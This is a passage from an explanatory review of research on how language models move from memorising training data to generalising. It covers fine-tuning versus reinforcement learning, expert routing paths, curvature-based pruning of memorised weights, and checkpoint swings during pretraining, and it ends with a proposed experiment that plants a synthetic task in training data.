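They compared three ways of teaching the 64 problems to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning rewarded programs that passed the tests. For in-context learning, they put the original problem and its solution in the input. Since more training tends to raise every score, they compared the two trained versions at points where both solved about the same share of the original problems. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

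| Method | Original | In C++ | New story | Same family | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| In-context learning | 65 | 57 | 63 | 17 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning helped very little once the story changed. The fine-tuned model had learned to choose a suitable algorithm for the original problems, but with a new story it chose a wrong one nearly as often as before training. Its C++ programs also failed to compile 17.6% of the time, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning, perhaps because it had copied the surface form of Python solutions.

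In-context learning handled new stories very well but hurt performance when the solved example was only loosely related. Its high scores also depend on someone supplying the right example. A language model choosing from all 64 examples could find the match for the nearer variants, but the two most distant kinds had no closely matching example.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning turns memorising into transfer more efficiently. Matching the models by their scores on the training problems doesn't quite establish this, because a model can solve a training problem without having stored it. The model trained by reinforcement learning never imitated the reference solutions, and its score rose 13 percentage points even on unrelated problems. Some of its success on the training problems may therefore come from better programming in general. If so, it had memorised less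 than the fine-tuned model with the same score, and the comparison did not hold memorisation constant.

Reinforcement learning's advantage on distant problems also does not always hold. With 256 starting problems, and in a separate test on a Llama-based model, the methods gave similar results at the two greatest distances, but reinforcement learning still did better on closer variants.

The source of the solutions matters as well as the training method. The model kept more of its ability on distant problems when it imitated correct solutions it had written itself than when it imitated reference solutions. In *Logic-RL*, the same method, known as rejection sampling, raised memorisation quickly for little gain. These results are compatible because *Logic-RL* compares the method with reinforcement learning, while the other experiment compares different kinds of imitation. Together, they show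 why "fine-tuning memorises" is too broad a conclusion.

Faster learning did not help the model transfer to more distant problems either. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues added hints about the algorithm during reinforcement learning, the model reached 60% on the original problems after 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. It then did about as well on the near variants as it had without hints, but worse on the distant ones. The hints would have looked like an improvement if the experiment had measured only how quickly the model learned the training problems.

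### Paths through a mixture of experts

The tests described so far need carefully constructed questions. Li and colleagues instead looked for a sign of generalising in a language model's internal activity during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from general text. They studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each of its layers has many small networks, called experts, and sends each input through only a few of them.

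An input's path is the sequence of experts that process it. Li and colleagues compared the paths of different inputs by their edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. The paths 3-7-1-4 and 3-7-5-4 have a distance of 1. A second measure compares the experts chosen for a single input in neighbouring layers, using lists of numbers that represent the experts.

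They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. After that point, the paths of different passages grew more alike, and each passage's path became more consistent from layer to layer. This suggests that the model kept replacing separate ways of processing similar passages with shared ones, even though its loss on them had stopped improving. Both measures tracked accuracy on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

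This resembles small networks, where the general circuit can grow while the training loss is flat. Li and colleagues call it "local" grokking, because different groups of passages reached a low loss at different times, and accuracy on related test questions rose later still. This delay was longer for groups that the model took longer to memorise.

The evidence for a jump in accuracy is weaker than the evidence about the paths. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the point after which the model consistently answered them correctly, then plotted accuracy for each group. Accuracy within a group will rise at about that point even if overall accuracy improves smoothly. They matched groups of passages with groups of questions by text similarity, so the length of each delay also depends on that matching.

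The correlations also come from only ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both rise steadily during training will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. A firmer test would be whether the path measures predict which of several models at the same stage of training generalises best.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* supports another finding from small networks. It tracked individual features, the patterns a model represents internally, through pretraining. The model seemed to learn simple statistics before features, with most features starting to form around the same point and the more complex ones later. This agrees with Belrose and colleagues' finding that language models learn the frequencies of words and word pairs before longer patterns.

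### Removing weights that few examples share

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) remove part of a model rather than only observing it. They rely on curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised example, some directions have high curvature, because a small change to the weights along them destroys the memory.

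Averaging over many examples reverses which directions have the higher curvature. Suppose one direction matters to a single example in 1,000, with a curvature of 50. Its average curvature is 0.05. Another direction matters to all 1,000 examples, with a curvature of 1 for each, so its average is 1. Directions that store individual examples therefore have lower average curvature than directions that many examples share.

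Merullo and colleagues split the weights in three late layers of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, into components. They estimated each component's average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. They then kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

Before the edit, the model could continue nearly all of a set of training passages word for word for 48 tokens, but afterwards it could do so for 3.4% of them. On a set of famous quotations not used to tune the method, recall fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave it just as uncertain, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

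Other abilities suffered to very different degrees.

| Ability | Share of original performance left |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recall | 3–16% |

Rare facts were more fragile than common ones. Accuracy on the names of company chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but gave the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220 instead of 260.

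The loss of arithmetic has two plausible explanations. The model may use a collection of narrow heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues found in other language models, or it may use a precise general method that occupies few weights and breaks easily. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Ordinary text contains little arithmetic, so even a perfect procedure for addition could have low average curvature. The measurement seems to show how widely the model uses a component across the sampled text, which is not quite the same as whether the component works on new cases. Vaintrob's ranking of circuits also depends on how many cases a circuit serves.

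In a more controlled test, Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. After the edit, the classifier returned the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Because the experimenters had created the exceptions, these results clearly show that the edit separated stored exceptions from the general solution.

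The result in language models may not depend on curvature. A simpler edit, which ranks components by their size in the weights and ignores curvature, reduced recall to 3.0% on the training passages and 17.5% on the quotations. In the image classifier, however, the curvature method restored more of the true labels than the simpler edit did.

Work on diffusion models also suggests that a measure can be useful for a whole model and still fail on individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the input rather than the weights. The curvature on training images starts to differ from the curvature on new images when the model as a whole begins to memorise. But the curvature at a single image does not indicate how many times the model has copied it.

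### Abilities that come and go

Most of these studies compare a few checkpoints, or only finished models. Wen, Wu and colleagues examined many more checkpoints in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a May 2026 blog post. They studied two sizes each of OLMo3 and Apertus, models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints. In their main tests, a tempting pattern conflicts with the right answer.

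One prompt gives the answers to 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189, which are 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that subtracts answers 8. Another test repeats the same answer in every example. A third swaps the labels of film reviews, so that favourable reviews count as negative. The other tests use statements that sound true but are false, or the reverse; questions whose intuitive answer is wrong, such as the price of a ball that costs a dollar less than a bat; and biographical details from which the model has to infer who they describe.

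The larger OLMo3 model, with 32 billion weights, scored 81% on the counting test after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such changes "mode-hopping" and saw them on many of their tests, late in training as well as early. Smaller models improved more slowly and less steadily, or followed the tempting pattern throughout.

They ruled out several simple explanations. Accuracy on ordinary tests changed smoothly over the same checkpoints, so the models were not failing at everything. One more update on a random document hardly changed the results, even with a large step. Averaging the weights of five neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The swings also appeared in the answers' probabilities, so they did not come only from marking each answer right or wrong.

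Those probabilities don't show whether the underlying change is sudden. If the log-odds of 8 against 4 fall from 3 to −3, the probability of 8 falls from 95% to 5%. All the questions in a test share the same kind of tempting pattern, so a moderate shift in the log-odds could change nearly all the answers together. Plotting the log-odds would show whether they jump or only move back and forth across zero, where the two answers are equally likely.

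The evidence is also against the name's suggestion that the whole model changes from one mode to the other. On the test with swapped labels, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43 between results for two collections of film reviews, and below 0.1 between reviews and news topics. A checkpoint could follow the instructions in one subject and give the usual labels in another. The correlations were higher in larger models.

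Wen and colleagues explain the swings as competition between general and shallow circuits for limited capacity, with the outcome depending on recent training data. In a preliminary experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on data from periods when the model had moved either towards the general answer or towards the pattern. The model then moved steadily in the intended direction. With random data, it kept swinging. This supports the claim that data matter, but the tests record only the model's answers, so they can't show that separate circuits compete or that limited capacity is the reason.

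The swings may affect what a model learns later. A checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens did well on the tests and one from 4.9 trillion did badly. After further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint did better than both the later one and the final model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a similar disadvantage of longer pretraining. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, OLMo-1B was over 2% worse on several standard tests when pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. But a model that gradually becomes harder to fine-tune would produce that result without any switching, so the result supports choosing an earlier checkpoint more than it supports switching as the explanation.

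The collapse on the counting test began and ended within 40 billion tokens, so a study with ten checkpoints could easily miss it. Standard measures of complexity did little to predict which checkpoints would generalise. For each measure, Wen and colleagues chose the layer where it worked best and found average correlations of 0.45 to 0.54, while random numbers reached 0.40 by the same procedure. The measures did well on some tests and failed on others, and checkpoints that generalised well could have either simple or complex internal activity.

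### Planting a known task in real training data

The evidence that findings from small tasks carry over to large language models is strongest where an intervention has the effect those findings would lead us to expect. Fine-tuning on puzzles produced both stored answers and general skill, and deleting components that few examples share removed random labels from an image classifier and memorised passages from a language model. The evidence is weaker for claims about timing. The finding of grokking in OLMoE depends on a looser definition of memorising and on how the experimenters grouped the questions. The repeated reversals in OLMo3 do not clearly fit a theory in which a more efficient circuit gradually replaces a less efficient one.

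A decisive experiment would put a synthetic task in the training data of an ordinary language model. The experimenter could invent an operation on made-up words, so that the model could not learn it from web text, and scatter equations that use it through the pretraining data. Some equations would have random answers, as in Doshi and colleagues' addition tables. The experimenter would also leave out a whole block of word pairs, to test whether the model had learned the rule or only heuristics that work near the training cases. Zhang and Emami have already mixed test questions into the training text of models with up to 27 billion weights, so the method is practical at a moderate scale.

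The experimenter would vary the number of equations, how often each appears and the amount of other text, and train several models per setting with different random seeds. She would then compare these models with small networks trained on the equations alone. Results from small networks can be extrapolated if the number of equations needed to learn the rule changes little, or predictably, as the amount of other text grows, but not if it varies widely with the choice of other text, even if the same circuits eventually form.

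The planted task would also test the internal measures. After deleting the low-curvature components, the experimenter could check the random answers and the missing block separately. If the model loses the random answers but still applies the rule to the missing block, curvature distinguishes memorising from generalising for that task. If it loses both, low curvature probably indicates that the model seldom uses a skill, and the decline in arithmetic would not be evidence that language models memorise sums.
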